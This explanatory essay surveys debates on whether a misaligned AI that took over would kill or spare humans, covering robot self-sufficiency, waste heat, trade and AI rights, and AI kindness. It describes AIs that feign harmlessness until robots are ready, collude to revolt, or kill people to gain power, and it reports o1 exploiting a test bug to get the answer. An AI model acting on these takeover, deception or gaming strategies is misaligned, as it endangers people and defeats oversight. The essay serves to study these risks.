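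Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison understated how much power a company has over its own AI. He expected the defences to make a real difference if everyone at OpenBrain pushed for them. Kokotajlo conceded this, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior staff were worried. Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would go to so much trouble. The two roughly agree on whether the checks could work, but differ on whether anyone would be suspicious enough to run them. In *AI 2027*, the company has decided by the end of 2027 that its AI is safe.

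### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

Holden Karnofsky argues in an essay on Cold Takes that having many AIs to check one another would not protect humans if the AIs all had goals that conflict with ours and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were compared with humans. Karnofsky estimates that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run even more copies. They could behave well for years and then revolt together, much as people start fighting in a civil war once they see a chance of success.

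Finnveden likewise expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and then "divide the spoils". Demski thinks having separate companies might not help much, since they train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so if one company's AI turns out badly, the others may turn out badly in the same way.

Davidson asked why the AIs would make a deal with each other instead of with humans. A single defector could expose the plot. Humans can also offer a contract that courts can enforce, whereas an AI planning a coup is asking its partners to trust it even though it lies and breaks the law. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win, for much the same reason. And an AI that gets less and less value from each extra bit of wealth might accept a fairly modest payment from humans.

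Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought a deal with a superintelligence would be worthless, because humans couldn't enforce it once the AI no longer needed them. Finnveden thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make a generous offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. He also expected that humans would eventually be unable to judge an informer's evidence, because they wouldn't understand the technical arguments about which AI was lying. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent at making deals and that humans might not, but noted that a few people could make an offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree.

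Davidson's case is good for AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people, but it weakens as the gap grows, and nobody can yet test it on superintelligent AIs. Rivalry between AIs would help only if at least one powerful AI had a reason to protect humans. If they were all indifferent to people and couldn't agree on anything, they might fight a war that killed most of us.

### What an AI would need in order to outlive us

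RAND's fourth requirement is that an AI keep running after the people who maintain it have died. This is a much more solid obstacle because it doesn't depend on anybody being vigilant. An AI that killed everyone before it could meet this requirement would also destroy itself. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR turned the requirement into a milestone for forecasters, defining an AI population as self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

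The AIs would need robots to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house their computers. Chips wear out, so the robots would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits onto the wafers with some of the most complicated machines ever made. They would have to make those machines too, along with spare parts and more robots. In the long run, they would need to find new raw materials and survive rare disasters, such as a solar storm that damages the grid.

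Much of the knowledge needed for this isn't written down. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI might be clever enough to work it all out, but it couldn't be sure without trying. If it killed everyone first, it would be betting its existence on skills it had never tested.

An AI wouldn't need to do everything on the first day. If all humans died, they would leave behind an enormous number of chips, batteries and solar panels, and a small group of AIs might run on these while they learned to make new ones. They would have to move fast, since much of the electricity grid would probably fail within days. This would be a reckless plan for an AI that could safely wait, but one that expected humans to shut it down within a week might try it.

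Dependence on human labour would also protect only some people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Fifty million is about 0.6 percent of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and builders, so the true number is higher, but an AI could still kill most people and keep the labour it needed until it had robots.

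The number of people an AI needed would also fall over time. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and robots, thinks AIs could run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He still expects this to take a great many people, because the jobs that are hard to automate are spread around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, might need someone on site. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might eventually be enough. An AI could then rely on a small group it had threatened or won over.

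### How fast a robot economy could grow

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how quickly machines could multiply once AI could do all human work. It uses US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one owns. In today's economy, building twice as many factories would be pointless, because there would be nobody to work in the new ones. If factories could also make the workers, all of their output could go into building more factories, power stations and robots. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

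Binder finds that such an economy would double in size about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. This assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. Better methods would make it grow faster. An economy that spent half its output on people would double every 20 months, and one that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Economies don't grow this fast now because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

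Growth would be slower in the first few years, because the world has few robots and few machines to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions. A handful of jobs that only humans could do wouldn't slow growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

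In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times as much industry, but a six-month lead means only about 1.4 times as much. This favours Davidson's view on rivals, at least for wars that depend on who has more drones, but it doesn't rule out a decisive lead in software.

Binder's calculation starts on the day when AI can do every job and control a robot as well as a person can. It doesn't include an estimate of when that day will come, and Cotra's and Lee's estimates differ by decades. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could arrive within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years, gives 50 years as a middle guess, and allows a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

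Cotra and Binder disagree with Lee mainly about robots' bodies. Cotra and Binder think robots are held back by the AI that controls them, and Binder points out that people with two-hooked artificial hands have farmed and welded. If that's right, progress in AI will fix most of the problem. Lee thinks the hardware is far behind too. Human hands are full of sensors and heal when cut, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor failed every week wouldn't be worth buying. Lee also reported on delivery robots that seemed about to become widespread but still weren't six years later.

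### Robots in 2026

Robots are nowhere near running the economy today. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate, the stock would double in about eight years. Most of these machines do a narrow job in a fixed place, while people nearby bring parts and fix faults.

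Humanoid robots, which could in principle do the jobs of the people nearby, are increasing in number much faster, though from a tiny base. Fortune (2026) reported that manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

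Few humanoid robots do useful work. In Counterpoint's count, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that more than 85 percent of humanoid deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a robotics founder's estimate that only a few thousand are actually working. Even ambitious plans are small. GXO, a logistics company, plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

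Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 robots to ship in 2026. If an AI needed factories that could make 50 million a year, output would have to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. That would take ten years if output doubled every year, or five if it kept quadrupling as shipments have this year. IDC expects much slower growth, to about 510,000 robots in 2030. These figures don't account for robots that break down or can't use their hands properly, or for a superintelligence that redesigns them.

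An AI that took over in the next year or two would therefore have a strong reason to keep a great many people alive, whatever its goals. That reason gets weaker as robots learn to do more jobs. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* raises the objection that people might notice an AI building a secret robot industry and attack it before it was finished. But the AI may not need to build one in secret. Cotra expects chipmakers and AI companies to automate their own work as fast as they can, because it will be cheaper, and governments will want the factories for fear of falling behind. An AI that meant to kill everyone could help with this automation and wait. Until the robots were ready, it would have good reason to behave like an AI that meant no harm.

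## Why an AI with no interest in humans might kill them

Once robots can do all the work, an AI no longer needs people, but that doesn't mean it would kill them. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, gives three reasons it might: killing people could help it win or keep power, they could die as a by-product of its industrial expansion, or it could actively want them dead or changed.

Killing to gain power makes most sense for a fairly weak AI. A plague or a war could cripple the governments and armies that might stop it, whereas a much stronger AI could probably take control without one. Greenblatt thinks an AI that had won only narrowly might also kill most of the survivors afterward so that they couldn't rise against it. But killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them.

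An AI could kill people without any hostility, as a by-product of building factories and power plants as fast as it can. The construction could ruin the places where people live, much as road builders destroy anthills. The AI might overheat the planet, strip forests and soil for materials, or remove people who were slightly in the way. Greenblatt considers this the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover, and an active wish to harm people the least likely.

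Training could still produce such a wish. Almost everything a language model learns from involves humans, so its goals might end up being about them in a distorted way. For example, if developers reward an assistant whenever its users seem satisfied, it might learn to want satisfied users rather than to help people. With enough power, it could rewire everyone's brain to be permanently satisfied, which counts as death under Greenblatt's rule. A commenter on the notes expects that if any concern for humans survives in such an AI's goals, it will almost always be of this sort, with crude simulated people praising the AI's work all day. An AI might also hurt people to threaten someone else who cared about them.

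Greenblatt thinks all this is unlikely because a goal about the particular people alive today is oddly specific. An AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something broader, such as satisfied minds in general. This is only slightly reassuring, because such an AI could make its own satisfied minds and would then have no more use for existing people than an indifferent AI would.

### Soares's argument from indifference

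Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, sets out why an AI that felt nothing towards people would still destroy them. The argument has four premises:

1. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so an AI can do better with more of them.
2. Humans use both. Their bodies are made of matter, and they depend on plants, animals and sunlight that the AI could put to other uses.
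3. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival.
4. An AI that is completely indifferent to humans gives no weight to the harm it does them.

Together, these imply that the AI will kill people whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so. Soares thinks the resources and the possible rival are each reason enough, so he calls the result "overdetermined".

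An AI with no interest in humans might kill them for a tiny gain. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that the land receives from sunlight in a day. That is very little to an AI that expects to run for millions of years, but a truly indifferent AI will take it if the energy is worth more than the effort of collecting it. The AI could also kill people indirectly, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth.

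Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the energy in living things is "a rounding error" and that rapid industrialisation would be much more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate.

The premise about rivals is weaker than the one about resources. Nobody can build a superintelligence without chips and electricity, and an AI that controls the chip factories can refuse to supply chips. Soares answers that killing people sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to catch every secret attempt to build a rival. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each human, which would use little energy compared with the human's body. This seems right for an AI that was firmly in control, but one that had barely won might not want to take the risk.

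Soares wrote the post for people who expect an indifferent AI to leave them alone. He says repeatedly that he isn't arguing there that an AI would be indifferent. He does believe that an AI probably won't care about people, because he thinks making it care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely, but that claim needs a separate defence.

Christiano thinks pure indifference is less likely to kill humans than wars between AIs, weak AIs that kill to win, or AIs with odd preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

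### How soon industry could overheat the Earth

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Today this heat warms the planet only slightly, and the greenhouse effect of human emissions is nearly 70 times as strong. But an AI that burned no fossil fuels would still produce waste heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before the heat made its planet uninhabitable, and the same physics applies to an AI's factories.

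The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. To stay at a steady temperature, it has to radiate the same amount into space. The radiation from a warm body is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and from space the Earth looks like a body at about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. That is colder than the ground because most of the radiation escapes from high in the atmosphere. If the planet became 30 degrees warmer, its radiation would rise by a factor of

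(285 ÷ 255)⁴ ≈ 1.56.

Industry would therefore have to add about 56 percent to the heat that the Earth gets from the Sun. That is roughly 6.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 3,400 times the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humans use now. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass this point in about 12 years, because twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096. Balbi and Lingam's formula starts from ground temperature and gives 49 percent instead of 56, which still takes about 12 doublings.

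| Doublings of energy use | Energy use compared with today | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 0.3 °C |
| 8 | 256 times | 2.6 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 10 °C |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 35 °C |
| 14 | 16,384 times | 99 °C |

Most of the warming comes at the very end. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12 degrees of warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and that at around 42 degrees the planet could start to lose its water. Some places near the poles might remain bearable after 30 degrees of warming, but with energy use doubling every year, they would become unbearable within another year or two.

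This calculation assumes that the heat comes from new sources, such as fusion reactors or power beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Even perfectly black panels covering the whole planet would warm it by only about 24 degrees, but they would leave people nowhere to grow food.

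The calculation also leaves out feedbacks, such as warming that melts ice and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. So Balbi and Lingam expect their formula to underestimate the warming. When they compared it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

The growth rate matters much more than either simplification. Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since the industrial revolution, and at that rate 12 doublings would take around four centuries. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that poorer ores, costlier energy, construction delays and human consumption could lengthen the doubling time from about one year to 2.2 years, and 12 doublings would then take 26 years. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also estimates that growth would reach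 a thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. Robot production is growing more slowly than this so far, with an average doubling time of about three years according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its industry into space or by blocking some sunlight with shades. Shades would keep the machines cool but would also reduce the light that crops need. Computer chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, so an AI that cared only about its machines could let the planet get far too hot for humans before it had any reason to cool it.

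### Why it wouldn't just go elsewhere

The rest of the solar system has vastly more energy and material than the Earth, but Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI could take the Earth's sunlight along with everything else. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, who could easily afford to give a stranger $77 but won't necessarily do so.

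The AI would also start on Earth, where it would need a large industry to launch the machines that would exploit the other planets. It might ruin the climate during that stage, even if it later moved nearly everything into space.

The objection would be more convincing if AIs wanted only a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would be satisfied with such AIs. He says that if OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods and ran harmlessly on a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. When the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, o1 found a mistake in the test setup, started a new copy of the target, and had it print the answer.

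This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. But o1 was persisting at a task people had given it, which is different from wanting every last watt of sunlight. Yudkowsky supports that stronger claim by arguing that training may give an AI a jumble of goals, and if even one of them can always be served a little better with more energy, the AI has a reason to keep expanding. A lazy AI might also build a successor that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

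### Whether trade would pay better than war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law could give AIs a selfish reason to remain peaceful. Today, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from the company's therefore has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to delete or retrain the AI before it can.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustration, humans and AIs get 3,000 points each if neither attacks and 1,000 each if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

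"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001 points, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

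Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for getting things sooner, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. This is true only if the preference is weak. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

3 ÷ (1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 percent a year would do better to attack. The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, whereas an AI with its own factories could keep getting richer after it had won.

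War also destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to make a deal. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. But the terms get much worse for humans as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it could expect about 94 percent from fighting and would refuse any deal that left humans more than about 6 percent.

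Trade can keep the peace in the long run only if humans also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own taxes would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do them. Similarly, an AI might hire people to look after its servers if its computing time were too valuable to use for controlling robots.

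Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes both parties will go on existing whether they trade or not. When cars replaced horses, owners could still have found jobs for the horses, but the work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many were slaughtered. European settlers in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but they often took the land instead because it was worth more to them than the trade.

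Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI will take its trading partners apart once it can make better ones from the same material. Binder's figures suggest that replacement workers could be cheap. If AI is good enough to control a humanoid robot, as the whole argument assumes, then a robot that cost $30,000 to build and worked nearly around the clock could do about $260,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover its cost in about six weeks.

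Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. They say trade would fail if an AI were short of something people need to live, such as energy. It would then do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it were short of computer chips instead, it could trade energy to people. They expect a more powerful AI to be less likely to run short of energy, since it might invent working fusion reactors.

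The heat calculation counts against this hope, because fusion would end the energy shortage but make the waste heat worse. The Earth's ability to get rid of heat would then limit the AI's growth, and people need the planet to stay cool.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite, and an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side could manufacture a cheaper substitute for the other, so the evidence is more relevant to the years when AIs still depend on human workers than to the period after a takeover.

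### Whether AIs would respect human property

People might not need to sell their labour if they owned enough land and shares to live on. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that it matters more for humans and robots to keep the peace than to share values. He has compared our position to that of someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has little work to offer and doesn't need the locals to share their tastes, but does need them to respect property.

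AIs would have their own reasons to want stable law. They would trade with each other and make long-term investments, and would not want to lose their assets to whoever became strongest. If AIs took everything humans owned because humans had become weak, an older AI might fear that newer models would do the same to it.

This would protect people only if AIs couldn't make an exception for humans. Colonial powers often enforced property law strictly among settlers while taking Indigenous people's land, and the settlers didn't conclude that their own farms were at risk. AIs could distinguish machines from humans at least as clearly.

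AIs might also need law less than we do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture summary, attributes much of law's value to human weaknesses: we can't process much information, we play favourites, and we find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. AIs without these weaknesses would have less reason to value the rule of law, though they would still need some way to settle disputes if their goals conflicted.

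Humans might die from the heat even if AIs always respected property rights. A thousand AIs could each run factories on land they had bought honestly and together make the planet too hot for humans. Preventing this would require a law against overheating the Earth and someone with the power to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have legal duties as well as rights, such as a ban on improving their own abilities without human oversight. They expect this to work for moderately powerful AIs, which are strong enough to be dangerous but still have something to lose from a war. If the first AIs that humans consider for rights are already so powerful that they would lose almost nothing in a war, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Their proposal is meant to prevent a takeover and offers little protection after one, when no court could enforce a judgment against the AI.

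### If many AIs held power

Soares writes about "the AI" as if a single system would rule the world, and several commenters objected that many AIs might share power. Shared power might not help humans, because the AIs could agree to divide up the solar system and leave them out of the negotiations, much as Finnveden expects of AIs that plan a takeover together.

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that ruled alone could leave people some resources and lose almost nothing by growing a few days more slowly. An AI at war might lose everything to a rival that didn't wait, so it might take those resources. Soares doesn't expect long fights, because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly.

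Economic competition could have the same effect without a war. Competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back growth, as Binder has discussed with Forethought, a research organisation. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries begin with equal economies, and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. An AI that slowed its factories to keep the Earth habitable would similarly fall behind.

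Greenblatt considers a race between AIs one of the main ways in which a small wish to keep humans alive could fail to save them. Every AI in the race might prefer that people survive but still refuse to slow down unless the others did too.

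## Reasons an AI might have to spare humans

An indifferent AI might kill everyone for a tiny gain, but even a weak reason to keep people alive could lead it to spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources.

### What sparing people would cost

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a hole so that light still reaches the Earth. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

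π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this share to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune.

Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI article that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Ordinary farms would need much more because crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but an AI that wanted to feed everyone would have ample energy to do so. Having the energy would not by itself make the AI likely to use it this way. Similarly, the billionaire Bernard Arnault could make about 2 billion random $77 purchases before his fortune ran out, but any particular purchase would probably not be among them.

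An AI that meant to spread to other stars would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. It would lose more by delaying, because the universe is expanding and every year some distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of any probe launched from here. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of everything reachable.

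In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping biological humans alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would use up one part in 60 billion of long-run resources. A full year's delay would still use up less than a billionth, which Greenblatt gives as a probable upper limit for preserving the Earth itself. Keeping people in a shelter while industry wrecked the planet would take even less. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, equivalent to a delay of less than two days.

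Delay would lose an AI more if alien civilisations are expanding towards us, because they would claim some of the galaxies it failed to reach first. Matolcsi reckons that any such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have got here. He puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. At that rate, a month's delay would lose slightly less than a billionth, but a year's delay would lose ten times Greenblatt's limit.

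All these fractions are shares of what an AI might eventually own. When it has just taken over, it owns little beyond the Earth, so sparing people is a small sacrifice only for an AI that cares about the very long run.

### Whether slight caring would be enough

Paul Christiano estimates that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He argues that almost any preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would pay more than that for many minor causes, including the decent treatment of fictional characters.

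Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of AI, made a similar argument in reply to Soares. He thinks an AI would need few resources to give people much better lives than mere survival in captivity. It wouldn't have to confine them to the solar system or limit their technology, and the AIs that guarded them could also maintain their habitat.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it for doing so. A commenter on his notes puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Experiments on current models offer some evidence about whether AIs care, but most of the argument has been about what kinds of mind are likely to care.

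Christiano's main evidence is how humans treat weaker creatures. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) reprints his exchange with Soares on the subject. People have a messy mix of preferences, and he thinks they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. Someone who is confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must expect it to be at least a million times less kind than we are. An AI with messier preferences is more likely to have a kind one among them.

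Evolution had no goal of making humans kind to strangers or cows, whereas AI developers reward their systems for treating people well and train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind. Christiano accepts that, with humans as the only example, one could argue that the probability of AI kindness is 50 percent or somewhat lower, but he finds a figure near zero absurd. He also accepts that training could remove an AI's kindness if kindness were a serious handicap often enough.

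Soares answers that human kindness came from many accidents of our history. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that a very different mind would differ in the details, and people probably wouldn't recognise the result as niceness. Christiano replies that a long list of accidents makes kindness in other minds more likely. He argues that if ten separate things made humans kinder, other minds will probably have their own ten, and humans are less likely to be unusual than if kindness had a single cause.

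Soares has two further objections, which apply even to an AI that cares a little about humans. The AI may not devote even a tiny share of its resources to them, because it may have a slightly different use for those resources that it likes better. It may also care about people in a distorted way, so that it keeps something alive without giving anyone a life they would want.

The builder who drains a pond and pays to have the newts moved is a test of both objections. Suppose the builder likes newts enough to spend $50 on them, but a wildlife charity offers to use the same $50 to create a better pond elsewhere, with more newts. The builder gives the money to the charity, and the newts in the old pond die. The builder really did like newts, but newts in general rather than the ones in that pond. Soares similarly says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could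 help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

Suppose the builder does save these particular newts, but puts them in a bright, heated tank because they look livelier there. The newts survive, but in conditions they would hate if they could have opinions. Christiano replies that most people who wanted to help a creature would notice that it hated the help and try something else. If they weren't sure what to do, they could leave it alone.

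That reply is convincing about the tank, since anyone who cares what the newts want has a reason to take them out of it, but it is less convincing about the charity. Christiano says people care about the actual cows in front of them as well as about cows in general, and he expects some AIs to do the same. Another commenter doubts that an AI would keep favouring existing people after thinking it over, when it could make new beings it liked better. For example, a language model might prefer minds that were even better than humans at producing internet text. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a kind AI would care about the particular people who already exist.

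Soares also worries about an AI that tries to give people what they ask for. A person might ask it to take away their grief, then their boredom, then their envy, and approve of every step. After fifty requests, they might be someone who would have horrified their original self. An AI could avoid this by granting fewer wishes, so the problem seems to threaten the quality of people's lives more than their survival.

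The exchange made Soares slightly more open to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them, and he wasn't sure he would go above 90 percent confidence in his original view. He also agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way, those alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

"Slight" is also easy to misjudge because it is relative to everything the AI could own. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85 percent described an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. The commenter thought this AI would slow its expansion to spare us. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as much as 8 million stars to avoid that. But on Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has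 100 billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, or 25 trillion points. The AI would therefore accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to save everyone on Earth, and would kill us all if sparing us took a month.

### How a real motive could fail

Delay would matter to an impatient AI. If it valued everything 20 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 1.8 percent of what it wanted by waiting a month, nearly 20 million times as much as a billionth of it. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that an impatient AI has less reason to attempt a takeover, because what it gained would have lost much of its value by the time it won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

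In a race between AIs, delay puts even a patient AI at a disadvantage. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month falls about 6 percent behind a rival that doesn't, and that gap might decide a war.

An AI might also fail to spare humans through neglect, even if it thought sparing them was worth the resources. A company that earns $100 billion a year could spend a billionth of that, $100, on moving a bird's nest off a building site. Everyone at the company might agree that this was worth $100, but the nest could still be bulldozed because it was nobody's job to have it moved. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are generally bad at handling tiny priorities that need few resources and are unconnected to their other work. He thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might do better, and calls this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

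A small motive to spare humans would prevent almost no deaths during a takeover. Suppose that releasing a plague would raise an AI's chance of winning by one in a million. If winning gets the AI nearly everything it wants, releasing the plague is worth about a millionth of that to it. If it values sparing people at only a billionth, the plague is worth a thousand times more. The AI would release the plague, though it might take good care of the survivors afterwards. It would hold back during the fighting only if caring about people were one of its main aims.

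### Science and caution

An AI with no fondness for humans might still find them useful or worry about how others would react if it killed them. Shulman thinks that Soares neglected such practical reasons, which don't need to be strong when sparing humans would take so few of the AI's resources. Turchin (2021) addressed *Message to Any Future AI* directly to hostile AIs, telling them that there were several practical reasons not to exterminate humanity.

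Scientific interest is the simplest of these reasons. Humans are the only known species to have built a technological civilisation, and an AI that expected to meet others might want to study how such species think. It would also be interested in where it came from. But it wouldn't need to keep everyone alive for this. A few thousand people might be enough, or a large collection of stored scans of people, which the AI could run whenever it had a question. Scientific interest might therefore prevent extinction without saving most people, and those kept as experimental subjects may not have lives worth wanting.

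An AI might also spare humans out of caution, because it can't be sure that it will always be the most powerful agent. It might eventually meet an older civilisation that treats anyone who exterminated their own makers as a danger. If the AI could lose a tenth of its resources in such a meeting, using a billionth of them to spare humans would be worthwhile if this reduced the chance of that loss by more than one in 100 million.

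But this arithmetic works equally well for other fears. Some other civilisation might dislike humans, or want the AI to have built giant gold statues, and if precautions take so few resources, the AI could justify taking them against almost anything. Caution favours sparing humans only if beings that would object to the killing are more common, or more powerful, than beings that would approve of it. Greenblatt gives a reason to think they are. He guesses that evolved species or their descendants control perhaps half of the resources that anyone controls, and evolved species generally don't want to be exterminated. Even if their share were only a thousandth, he thinks they would have enough resources to compensate the AI for its restraint.

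### Selling people to aliens

An AI might spare humans because someone other than present-day humans might reward it for doing so. Aliens are the most straightforward example, because the AI could meet them.

Soares thinks it quite plausible that an indifferent AI would scan people's brains before killing them, in case somebody wanted to trade for the scans. Storing the scans would take few resources. As the AI spread through space, it might meet an alien civilisation that felt sorry for extinct species and had something the AI wanted. The aliens would trade for the scans, run them, and give the people a small part of their territory to live in. Soares thinks aliens are more likely than the AI to care about us, because evolution would have shaped them as it shaped us. There may also be many alien civilisations, so it would be enough for a few of them to be kind.

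If the nearest expanding aliens are 100 million light years away, and they and the AI set out towards each other today at almost the speed of light, they will meet in about 50 million years. By Greenblatt's 300-year rule, humanity would count as extinct long before anyone revived it.

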